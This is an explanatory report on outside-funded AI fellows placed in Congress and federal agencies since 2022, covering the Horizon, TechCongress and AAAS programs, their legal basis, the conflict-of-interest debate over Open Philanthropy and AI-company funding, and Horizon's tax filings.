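# AI fellows in the US government after 2023: who paid for them, whether they stayed, and how to detect their influence

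## How outside-funded AI fellows came to work in Congress and federal agencies

An outside-funded fellow works full time in a government office for a fixed term while an outside organization pays the salary. Universities, scientific societies, think tanks and industry groups have sent such fellows to Congress for decades. In 2022, newer programs began placing specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) in congressional offices, federal agencies and the think tanks that advise both, with money from philanthropies and technology companies. The best known is the Horizon Fellowship, run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that began as a project of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

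The fellows became a subject of public debate in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an article about who paid them and why. Since then, people have asked whether the fellows are still in government and whether they have changed policy.

### Why government offices take fellows

Members of Congress rely on personal office staff, who each serve one member, and committee staff, most of whom the majority party hires. House offices lost 3,040 staffers between 1979 and 2015, while the Senate lost 35 positions, according to Brookings Institution figures cited in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* (2018) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

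The fellows who remain work on many subjects. TechCongress, a program that sends technologists to Capitol Hill, described its latest placements in *Where They're Serving*. One of its 2026 fellows came to the office of Representative Matt Van Epps of Tennessee as a technology specialist and handles science, space, cybersecurity, energy, natural resources, the environment, financial services, trade and education.

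The Office of Technology Assessment, an agency of Congress, wrote reports on technical questions for committees until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Congress has had no separate technology agency since. Fellows provide some of the missing expertise at no cost to the congressional offices where they work.

Critics and defenders of the programs agree on this diagnosis. Tim Stretton of POGO, who has pressed for tighter rules on fellows, urged a House committee to fund more expert staff so that offices would not have to depend on outsiders (testimony, *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*). Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico he hoped programs like his would one day be unnecessary.

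Federal agencies have a different problem, mostly about pay. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier 2025) recounts a warning from Lynne Parker, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, that private laboratories lure experts away with much higher wages. The Biden administration responded with a hiring drive, and by October 2024 the White House had reported 250 new AI practitioners.

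### The surge of 2023

Political interest in AI rose quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 senior figures at the leading AI companies signed a letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". In September Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began holding AI Insight Forums, closed meetings where senators heard from technology executives and researchers. Politico found at least two Horizon fellows in photographs from the September meeting. On October 30 President Biden signed an executive order that, among many other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Days later his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, a center at the Commerce Department for testing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. It has since been renamed twice and is now CAISSI.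 Attention to safety then fell. Frazier observed that by February 2025 Vice President Vance had made clear in a speech in Paris that the new administration would not continue Biden's AI safety agenda.

Open Philanthropy announced the first class of fellows, 15 people, in 2022, and they started work that summer, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. One of the two in Congress was Max Katz, an astrophysicist who had worked for the chipmaker NVIDIA. He joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich to support its technology and energy work and the Senate AI Caucus. A year later, Heinrich was one of the three senators Schumer relied on most for AI legislation.

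Zwetsloot traces the idea back further, to 2019, when he was hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience. Hiring them felt risky, he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), and he had few programs to send them to. The program grew out of this hiring problem and a funder's existing interest in AI. The surge of 2023 explains at most why offices wanted more fellows and why reporters noticed them.

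### One placement from start to finish

Binghamton University reposted Horizon's call for its 2027 class as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*. The call lays out the steps by which an applicant, such as an engineer with five years of experience in machine learning and none in government, would come to work in Congress or a federal agency.

Applicants for Horizon's fellowship must apply by August 30, 2026, and choose the executive branch, Congress or think tank track. They answer written questions, go through interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November.

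The fellow trains remotely and part time from January to March 2027, while keeping her job. The course teaches how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis, and ends with a weekend in Washington. The previous year's course also covered debates on AI and biosecurity policy, according to *Horizon Fellowship*, a summary on the grant-listing site Grantable.

Fellows match with offices in April and May. They decide which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Interested offices make offers, and the fellows choose among them. Most fellows get more than one offer, and nearly all find a place. Because Horizon can't put a fellow in an office that doesn't want one, any influence it has on policy must come before the offers, through whom it admits, what it teaches them and which offices it introduces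 them to.

Horizon fellows start in the summer. The standard base salary is $130,000, plus $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development. Junior fellows get a base of $78,000 and may work only at think tanks. Horizon added a senior level in 2027, which pays $190,000 or more. The standard base has risen by about a quarter since 2023, when it was $105,000. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that year that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

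During a placement, the host office (a congressional office, committee, agency or think tank) directs and supervises everything the fellow does. Hosts stress this supervision. Heinrich's spokesperson, for example, told Politico that the senator's AI fellow always worked under senior aides. The work can still be substantial. Open Philanthropy promised fellows on a web page that they would take part in "drafting legislation" and in educating members of Congress about technology.

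A Horizon fellow's term lasts 12 months, and she and her host can agree on a second. Some fellows change hosts between terms, for instance from a think tank to a Senate office. Horizon funds a fellow for at most two years. She then either leaves government or moves to a permanent job on the government payroll, which can be called a conversion. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, had hired its Horizon AI fellow full time by October 2023.

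### TechCongress and AAAS

TechCongress is the program most similar to Horizon's. It is older, and its 16th cohort, in 2026, had 15 fellows, as many as Horizon's first class. It places fellows only in Congress and aims to build general technical competence there. Of the 15 descriptions of the 2026 fellows' work, nine mention AI, often alongside semiconductors, data centers or privacy, and none mentions catastrophic risk. Three fellows spend at least part of their time improving how Congress works, such as how staff track and process information.

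The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, runs a larger, looser program. Its alumni directory goes back to 1973, and in 2017–18 it arranged 26 fellowships in the Senate alone. According to POGO, more than 30 partner organizations, including the American Nuclear Society, select and pay their own fellows, and AAAS helps the fellows find offices in all three branches of government. The fellows are scientists and engineers of every kind, so AI was a minor subject for most of the program's history. AAAS later added a "rapid response cohort" of AI fellows for Congress with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, according to a news report reposted on the forum belfry.rip.

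### The legal basis

The text of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a nonprofit such as Horizon to pay fellows in federal agencies, but does not provide for this in Congress. Politico cited only this Act to explain how a nonprofit could pay fellows in both places. The Washington Examiner also claimed that the Act covers both, in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

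Under the Act, the head of a "Federal agency" may arrange to borrow an employee from another organization. In the U.S. Code, *Title 5* defines that term to cover executive agencies, military departments, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It does not list members' offices or House and Senate committees. The Office of Personnel Management may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office does not much resemble the Library of Congress. The eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, which contains the regulations in force in June 2026, repeats the list without adding any such office. The Act therefore covers a Horizon fellow at the Commerce Department but gives no visible authority for one who works for Senator Heinrich.

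The 1970 law covered state and local governments and universities, and Congress added "other organizations", including nonprofits, in 1978. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer advisory, research, educational or similar services to governments or to universities concerned with public management. The host agency certifies the nonprofit, and the agency, the nonprofit and the employee sign a written agreement. An assignment can last two years, and under the U.S. Code the agency head may extend it by up to two more. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost.

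The Act has also been used for appointments other than fellowships. In 2026 the Washington Examiner reported in *Documents show a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* that Jason Matheny, then a senior White House official, had used it to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, the think tank Matheny had founded, to help shape the administration's AI policy.

Two conditions in the personnel agency's guidance, OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, are hard to reconcile with a fellowship meant to start careers in government. An assignee must first have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the organization that lends them. Horizon's salaries start with the placement, and its 2027 call does not explain how fellows on the executive track meet that condition. OPM also tells agencies not to offer permanent appointments to people on assignment and not to use the program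 "to facilitate career changes." Read literally, this prevents an agency from simply keeping a fellow it has borrowed, so a fellow who wants to stay has to get a job by another route.

Congressional offices can host outside-funded fellows because each chamber's ethics rules make an exception to a ban on private support. The House forbids "unofficial office accounts," private money that supplements a member's official budget, and in 1977 its ethics committee extended the ban to donated labor. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) exempts fellowships if the program mainly benefits the fellow's education and does not give undue advantage to special interests. An office therefore should not give a fellow duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit to the sponsoring organization," apart from what the fellow learns. In the manual's example, a pharmaceutical company keeps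 paying a scientist while she works for the Science Committee. This is allowed as long as she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company.

The committee acknowledges that House rules technically cannot be enforced against people who are not House employees, and it recommends that offices ask fellows to agree to behave creditably. Stretton testified to Congress that the House keeps no records on fellows.

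On paper, the Senate is much stricter. Rule XLI (*United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*) requires anyone who works there full time for more than 90 days in a year without being on a government payroll to agree in writing to the Senate's code of conduct. The fellow's supervisor must report who pays the fellow, and how much, when the fellowship starts, at the end of every quarter and when it ends. Guidance from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) lets the supervising senator judge whether a program is mainly educational.

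The Senate also bars fellows from working on issues "related to the interest" of whoever funds them. For example, the Senate Select Committee on Ethics says in its published FAQ that a fellow whose sponsor is interested in federal tax policy for small businesses can't work on that policy. The committee adds that the restriction may keep a fellow out of some offices or committees altogether.

For AI fellows, the rule's effect depends on whose interest counts. Horizon pays its fellows and says it takes no policy positions, but Open Philanthropy, an early funder of Horizon, has had firm views about AI for years. If the rule covers only the organization that pays the fellow, a Horizon fellow can draft AI bills. If it also covers that organization's donors, the fellow looks much like the one whose sponsor had an interest in tax policy. The rule's wording favors Horizon, since it refers to the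 entity "providing such funding," and the Senate does not require an intermediary to disclose its own donors, but the rule's purpose favors the critics. Stretton has also considered the objection that an expert who may not work on her own field is of little use to anyone. He answers that fellowships exist to educate the fellow, not to supply offices with free labor. That is faithful to the rules but hard to reconcile with the reason offices want fellows.

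In practice, many offices never file the forms. POGO compared the AAAS directory with the Senate's files for the 230 fellows placed there between 2008 and 2018. It found that only 42 percent had submitted at least one of the two required forms, and 30 percent had submitted both. It also described a fellow who received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society while he worked on an energy bill that the society endorsed. The committee he worked for later hired him. Anyone counting AI fellows from official records will run into the same gaps in the Senate and will find no such records in the House.

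### Who counts as "AI safety-trained"

Few of these programs train people in catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Their fellows are often called "AI safety" staff, which wrongly suggests that they share this training. Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk.

There is some evidence on the other side. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks," although it also professed to value ideological diversity and to expect no particular worldview. An opportunities board for effective altruism lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "global catastrophic risks." Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and part of it gives priority to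 catastrophic risks from AI.

The first class of fellows had mixed backgrounds. Di Cooke came from a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk, and Hadrien Pouget had done research at the Center on Long-Term Risk. But Michael Yang, who had worked on algorithmic fairness, went to a project on equity in civic technology, and Krystal Jackson had been an organizer with Data for Black Lives, which in September 2023 helped convene a Capitol Hill briefing on the civil rights harms of existing AI, partly as a counterweight to Open Philanthropy's network. A program that selected for belief in catastrophe probably would not have picked Yang or Jackson. Even without screening, the funder and applicants may have found each other through shared interests.

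The technical experts in this report are better described as three groups. Horizon's AI and biosecurity fellows are the most likely to have encountered arguments about catastrophic risk, whether or not they accept them. General technologists, who make up TechCongress's fellows and most of AAAS's, understand software, data or some branch of science, but may never work on frontier AI. Specialists in model testing work mainly at CAISI, on the federal payroll, and measure what the most capable models can do, which is "AI safety" in the narrowest technical sense. Estimates of how much safety expertise Washington has kept depend heavily on which of these groups are included.

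### Presence and influence

Presence means that people who came through a program still work in government, which a staff list can show. Influence means that policy is different because they were there. Showing influence requires comparing what an office did with what it would have done without the fellow, which no one can observe.

The Horizon fellow in Senator Todd Young's office in 2023 showed little sign of influencing AI policy. A chart of placements might suggest otherwise, because Young was one of Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation, but the fellow's field was biosecurity. Young's spokesperson told Politico that the fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was busier with a national commission on biotechnology, on which Young sat. The office had a motive to play down the fellow's role, since a reporter was asking about outside money, but its account is plausible.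 Any effect the fellow had on biotechnology policy would not show up as influence on AI.

People with no government post can also influence policy. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation think tank, circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. That September he testified before a Senate subcommittee, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul."

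Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework that year, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been publicly urging Congress to adopt it. Blumenthal also had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI, and his office would not discuss whether the fellow was working on the plan. The framework alone does not show whether the proposal resulted from a think tank's memo supporting licensing, Altman's advice or the fellow, and Blumenthal may have wanted licensing anyway.

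## What journalists and financial filings showed about who pays the fellows

Much of what the public knows about the fellows' funding comes from two articles that Brendan Bordelon wrote for Politico in late 2023. The first, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, drew on interviews, documents and the biographies on Horizon's website. Bordelon found current or former Horizon fellows in nine government offices. Four were the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Richard Blumenthal, senators who played a large part in AI legislation. The others were the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

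The congressional part of this list is well supported. Spokespeople for Heinrich and Young, and staff of both committees, described their fellows' work. Blumenthal's office answered questions without denying that it had a fellow, and only Rounds's office did not reply.

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first class of 15 fellows, or a little under $200,000 each. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, would not say how much it had spent on fellows since then. He called the number "in flux" because it depended on how many fellows and hosts chose a second year. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

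Fellowships were a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI policy in Washington. It had given CSET, the Georgetown think tank, $97 million in two grants, more than 30 times what it set aside for the first fellows. In the spring of 2023 it gave RAND $15.5 million to spend on AI and biosecurity at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. If funding indicates influence, the think tanks deserve more scrutiny than the fellows. The fellows drew attention because they worked in the offices that write laws.

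Politico also traced Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that new AI laws would regulate. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. A year earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and OpenAI and Asana shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo. The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In September 2023 Matheny joined a new five-member trust that Anthropic had set up to help govern the company.

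Bordelon also noticed that Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included the preference, stated in Open Philanthropy's August 2022 document, for candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. Horizon may have wanted to hide this preference, or it may simply have written its own page after separating from Open Philanthropy.

### Six more fellows, partly paid for by AI companies

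In December, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described the AAAS "rapid response cohort" of six AI fellows. They had started in October with Heinrich, Rounds, Senators Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly, and the Senate Banking Committee. Heinrich and Rounds now had fellows from both programs. Five of the six had doctorates, and two had worked for large technology companies. Their placements ran until the end of August 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*.

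AAAS said Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had together provided about 35 percent of the cohort's funding, roughly the cost of two of the six fellows. Foundations, individuals and nonprofits gave the rest, including $150,000 from the nonprofit Horizon in what Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds."

The idea for the AI cohort came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised Microsoft's chief executive and was a strategic adviser to OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, he told the head of AAAS, Sudip Parikh, that the next regular class of fellows would not start until September 2024, too late for the debate in Congress. AAAS placed more than 270 fellows that year and seldom runs fellowships on a single issue, but it had the AI cohort working within about three months. Mundie wrote to friends who ran technology companies asking for money, and added a small amount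 of his own. He said he had not discussed the plan beforehand with any company he worked for, and OpenAI said he had not acted on its behalf. Neither OpenAI nor Google had given money to AAAS before.

According to AAAS, the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows went. That may well be true, but before any fellows were selected, Mundie, an adviser to two of the companies, had persuaded AAAS that Congress needed AI specialists that autumn and had helped raise the money for them. Without him, there might have been no fellows. Bordelon did not report any case in which one of the six favored a donor.

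Other programs differed in whether they accepted corporate money. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two technology fellows in House offices, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center technology policy group, said this was probably legal and almost certainly unethical. TechCongress began with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but by 2023 had stopped taking corporate money and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford Foundations. Its founder, Travis Moore, said he was wary of applicants who wanted to work only on AI.

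Horizon also supported other fellowship programs. It gave $240,000 to TechCongress in 2023 and $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which placed fellows in federal agencies, according to Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of Horizon's tax return. When Bordelon asked about conflicts of interest that October, Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed to TechCongress and AAAS as other groups that paid for congressional technology fellows. Horizon supported both groups that year. Counting only Horizon's own fellows therefore misses some of the places where Open Philanthropy's money may have gone.

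### Conflict of interest

Tim Stretton of POGO told Politico that fellows should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. He saw such a conflict at Horizon because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. He was just as critical of the AAAS cohort. He said most people would worry if Bank of America or Chase paid for staff on the Banking Committee.

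Levine called it "misguided" to think that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees were seeking profit. The $30 million for OpenAI was a grant for safety work and bought no shares. Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz did, but he promised to put any returns back into philanthropy.

If Moskovitz keeps that promise, he won't get richer from a law that helps Anthropic. But he would have more to give away, so his philanthropy still has a stake in the company's success. Marriage and friendship can also sway people who have no financial stake. Stretton's objection applied to any funder with specific policy interests, and Open Philanthropy had wanted government action on catastrophic risk for years, whether or not anyone profited from it.

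A stronger defense is that the funder had no control over the fellows. Levine said Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows," even while Horizon's founders were still its consultants. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to achieve specific policy outcomes. Once placed, fellows take direction from their hosts. If this is accurate, Open Philanthropy could not tell a fellow in Heinrich's office what to write, but it could still decide that Congress should have more specialists in AI and biosecurity, the two subjects in which it saw catastrophic risks.

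Horizon's 2022 tax return shows another tie to OpenAI. It lists Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, as secretary of Horizon's board, according to Civic Intelligence's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which reproduces the filing. The other two board members were Horizon's executives. But Toner was also one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, so a seat on a company's board does not make someone its advocate. Zwetsloot made a similar point about fellows who had come from AI companies, saying that some former employees were quite critical because of what they had seen there.

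### Concealment

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the leading AI companies. He asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying group, using a seemingly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

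Levine responded by stressing Horizon's independence from Open Philanthropy. This helps counter the charge that the funder controlled the fellows, but it doesn't address Skaggs's complaint, because the more independent the intermediary is, the harder it is for voters to see whose money supports a Senate aide.

The arrangement was largely public in 2023. Open Philanthropy had announced the first class of fellows, and Bordelon learned from Horizon's website that Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune's AI newsletter, exaggerated when it described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". Skaggs had a stronger case about the amounts, which both organizations declined to disclose.

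### Diversion from present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of existential danger would distract lawmakers from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said people in Washington felt that "we get one shot" before lawmakers moved on from a technology issue. If he was right, Congress would have less time for problems such as discrimination if it focused on extinction.

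RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should study catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. That is a fair answer for RAND, which can hire more analysts, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, where a few members and aides decide which bills to work on.

Replying for Horizon, Zwetsloot denied that it screened fellows for their beliefs and said they disagreed about long-term risks. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows had studied technology infrastructure in Africa, biotechnology research in Russia and how to audit AI tools for equity. One had helped run the federal program that sent out free COVID tests and masks. The House Science Committee said its fellow worked on its AI priorities, which included innovation and American competitiveness. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS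 and Science Act, which supports semiconductor manufacturing and scientific research.

None of this work is about human extinction, which is evidence against the charge as it applies to fellows, though the people who gave these examples had every reason to pick uncontroversial ones. The charge fits the think tanks better. Matheny and his RAND colleague Jeff Alstott urged Congress, under their own names, to act on long-term dangers. Raji and Venkatasubramanian were mostly talking about this wider network, and their criticism applies less to an aide who spent the year on semiconductor policy.

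### Licensing and the largest companies

Critics and defenders disagreed most directly about licensing, the proposal that companies should need government permission to work on advanced AI. Raji said that licensing would entrench the few companies able to cope with it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine argued that rules for frontier models would impose costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources" and give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, whose less dangerous systems would be exempt.

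Raji and Levine can both be right, because they have different small companies in mind. Suppose a license costs $10 million in testing and paperwork and only the most capable models need one. A start-up that makes scheduling software for hospitals would pay nothing, as Levine said, but a start-up that wants to build a frontier model would have to pay. The license would cost 8 percent of the $124 million that Anthropic raised in 2021, but less than 0.1 percent of the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by 2023. It would therefore protect the leading companies from start-ups that want to catch up. How much protection it gives depends on the real cost and on where the government sets the capability threshold, and neither Raji nor Levine gave a figure for either.

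The evidence about motives is mixed as well. Several people with ties to Open Philanthropy supported licensing. Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, also endorsed it, and Open Philanthropy had funded his work on the dangers of advanced AI in 2020. Altman wanted it too. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners."

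Clark's opposition to licensing is evidence against the view that the network was working for its friends' profits, since Anthropic had closer ties to Open Philanthropy than OpenAI did. But his reason supports Raji's economic argument, because he also expected licensing to favor particular companies. Most likely, Open Philanthropy's grantees wanted licensing because they feared advanced AI, and some large companies would have benefited from it anyway. A senator weighing the proposal would have needed to know about that benefit whatever the motive.

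### Whom Congress would ask instead

Defenders of fellowships also argued that without them Congress would depend on lobbyists. Zwetsloot said offices needed their own experts partly so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower them. Moore told Bordelon that he had founded TechCongress because of one such experience. About ten years earlier, as legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman, he had to work out his boss's position on a cybersecurity bill. He could not find anyone in Congress to answer his technical questions, so he asked a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable."

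Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, as Lazzaro noted. That was more than 20 times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first class of fellows.

Moore wanted fellows so that Congress would need the companies less. That is a good argument for TechCongress, which takes no corporate money, and for Horizon if one accepts that it is independent of its donors. It is a weak argument for the AAAS cohort, because companies with a direct interest in AI rules paid for about a third of it. Mundie defended the companies' support on almost the opposite ground. He thought Congress should hear more from people who build the technology, and said that anyone who wants to make good policy should talk to the people who "are doing the stuff."

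An aide to Wyden, whose office had one of the AAAS fellows, accepted part of the criticism. The aide called fellowships an "essential pathway" for underfunded offices to recruit experts, but said Wyden wanted Congress to pay for more experts of its own, which would reduce the need for fellowships.

### The comparison with Eric Schmidt

Venkatasubramanian said Open Philanthropy was using "the same playbook" as Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In March 2022, Politico reporter Alex Thompson revealed that Schmidt's philanthropic company, Schmidt Futures, had helped pay for staff in the Biden administration, especially at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A few days later, *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) recounted that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salary of Marc Aidinoff, who became the office's chief of staff.

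The money went through FAS because Schmidt Futures, a limited liability company, reportedly could not fund positions under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act directly. In December 2022, the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability found in its *TTP Report* that an FAS program with Schmidt's backing had placed at least 24 fellows in government.

Schmidt Futures' *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) made much the same defense that Horizon and AAAS made a year later. Schmidt Futures said it was one of 20 contributors to a shared fund, a neutral party distributed the money, and the White House office made its own appointments. But according to a letter from Senator Charles Grassley to the office's director (Grassley, 2023), a White House official wrote in an internal email in August 2021 that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff. That is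 hard to reconcile with Schmidt Futures' account, because at least one official connected a particular donor's money with a particular person. Aidinoff was a fellow for only six weeks before he became acting chief of staff.

In both networks a wealthy donor paid a nonprofit, which paid people in government, but the donors had different financial interests. Grassley listed several AI companies in which Schmidt had reportedly invested, including the defense contractor Rebellion Defense. Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic but had promised its returns to philanthropy. The networks also overlapped, since Horizon gave FAS more money in 2023 than it gave either TechCongress or AAAS.

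The biggest practical difference is in who can demand records. Grassley gave the White House office two weeks to list everyone working there under the Act, say whom FAS had paid, and hand over each assignment agreement with its conflict-of-interest terms. A similar request would turn up less about a fellow in a senator's office, because the Act does not cover that fellow.

### Horizon's money in its tax filings

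Some of the questions that Levine and Zwetsloot would not answer can be answered from tax filings. Most American charities file a yearly return, Form 990, which the public can read. For a charity like Horizon, the public version leaves out donors' names, and Civic Intelligence shows "RESTRICTED" in their place. But foundations have to list the grants they make, so one can often identify a donor by searching foundations' filings for grants to the charity.

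Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists those grants as $11,837,990 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The total, $11,937,990, equals Horizon's revenue for 2022.

Horizon's tax return confirms the match without naming anyone. To test whether a charity has broad public support, the form counts gifts from any one private donor only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support. For Horizon in 2022, that limit was $238,760, and it reported $11,599,230 in gifts above it. The two figures add up to $11,837,990, exactly the amount of the Good Ventures grant. All the money Horizon took in during its first year as a legal entity came from Open Philanthropy's circle.

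Grantable dates the Good Ventures grant to 2023, but Horizon already held $11.8 million in cash at the end of 2022. Horizon therefore had the money more than nine months before Levine declined to give Bordelon a figure. Levine was answering a question about spending on fellows, not grants to Horizon, but readers of the article learned of only $3 million. That earlier $3 million seems to have been separate, because Horizon spent $222,005 in 2022, far too little to pay 15 fellows from the summer on, and most of their salaries must have come from somewhere else. Open Philanthropy and its donors had probably committed close to $15 million by the time the article appeared.

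| Year | Horizon's revenue | Horizon's spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.9 million | $0.2 million | $11.7 million |
| 2023 | $4.4 million | $4.2 million | $11.9 million |
| 2024 | $13.1 million | $5.2 million | $19.9 million |

Horizon spent about $9.7 million in these three years, less than the Good Ventures grant alone. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in November 2023 that Horizon would need a wide range of funders to be sustainable. It found other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, but did not need them to cover its spending through 2024. By the end of that year it had enough in reserve to keep sending fellows for almost four more years at the same rate of spending, whatever happened to political interest in AI.

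From 2024 on, the original donors are much harder to identify. Grantable lists $7.5 million for 2024 from the National Philanthropic Trust, $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable and $300,000 from the Daffy Charitable Fund. If the dates are right, these three gifts made up about 86 percent of Horizon's revenue that year. No Good Ventures grant appears for 2024.

All three organizations run donor-advised funds. A donor gives money or shares to such an organization, takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends which charities should receive grants. The money legally belongs to the organization once it is given, so the organization reports the grant as its own on its tax return, without naming the donor who recommended it. The charity that receives the grant may know who the donor is, but the public doesn't. The calculation that identified Good Ventures does not work here either, because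 the 2 percent limit does not apply to gifts from other public charities. The trust listed the purpose of its grant as "health." The $7.5 million could have come from Moskovitz, from an employee of an AI company, or from dozens of unconnected people.

Donors use these funds for many ordinary reasons, mainly taxes and convenience, so their appearance in Horizon's accounts doesn't suggest that anyone was trying to hide. But the donors remain hidden all the same. Skaggs asked for full disclosure of who was behind the fellows, which a patient reader can work out from public documents for 2022 but not for most of the money in 2024.

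Grantable's total for Horizon from 2022 to 2024, $30.1 million, is not reliable because it exceeds Horizon's entire revenue for those years, which was $29.4 million including investment income. The problem seems to be a $6.5 million grant that the site lists for 2022 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which also runs donor-advised funds. Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund already account for all of Horizon's 2022 revenue, and the grant does not fit into 2023 or 2024 either.

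Horizon now says it accepts no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), a profile on a site for charities looking for grants. It relies on foundations, charitable contributions and individuals. This rules out corporate gifts like those AAAS took in 2023, but someone who got rich from shares in an AI company could still give through a donor-advised fund.

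Horizon's board has also changed. Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios as a member. He was chief technology officer of the United States in the first Trump administration and returned in 2025 as the president's science adviser. With a future Trump official on its board, Horizon is hard to describe as simply an arm of a Democratic donor's foundation.

### From access to decisions

Bordelon wrote in October 2023 that Horizon fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills." His main evidence was Open Philanthropy's promise that fellows would help draft legislation, along with photographs of two fellows at the Senate's AI forum. This shows what the fellows were expected to do and that two of them attended the forum, but not that any of them wrote part of a bill. Bordelon did not identify, in either of his articles, a passage that a fellow had written or a senator who had changed position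 on a fellow's advice.

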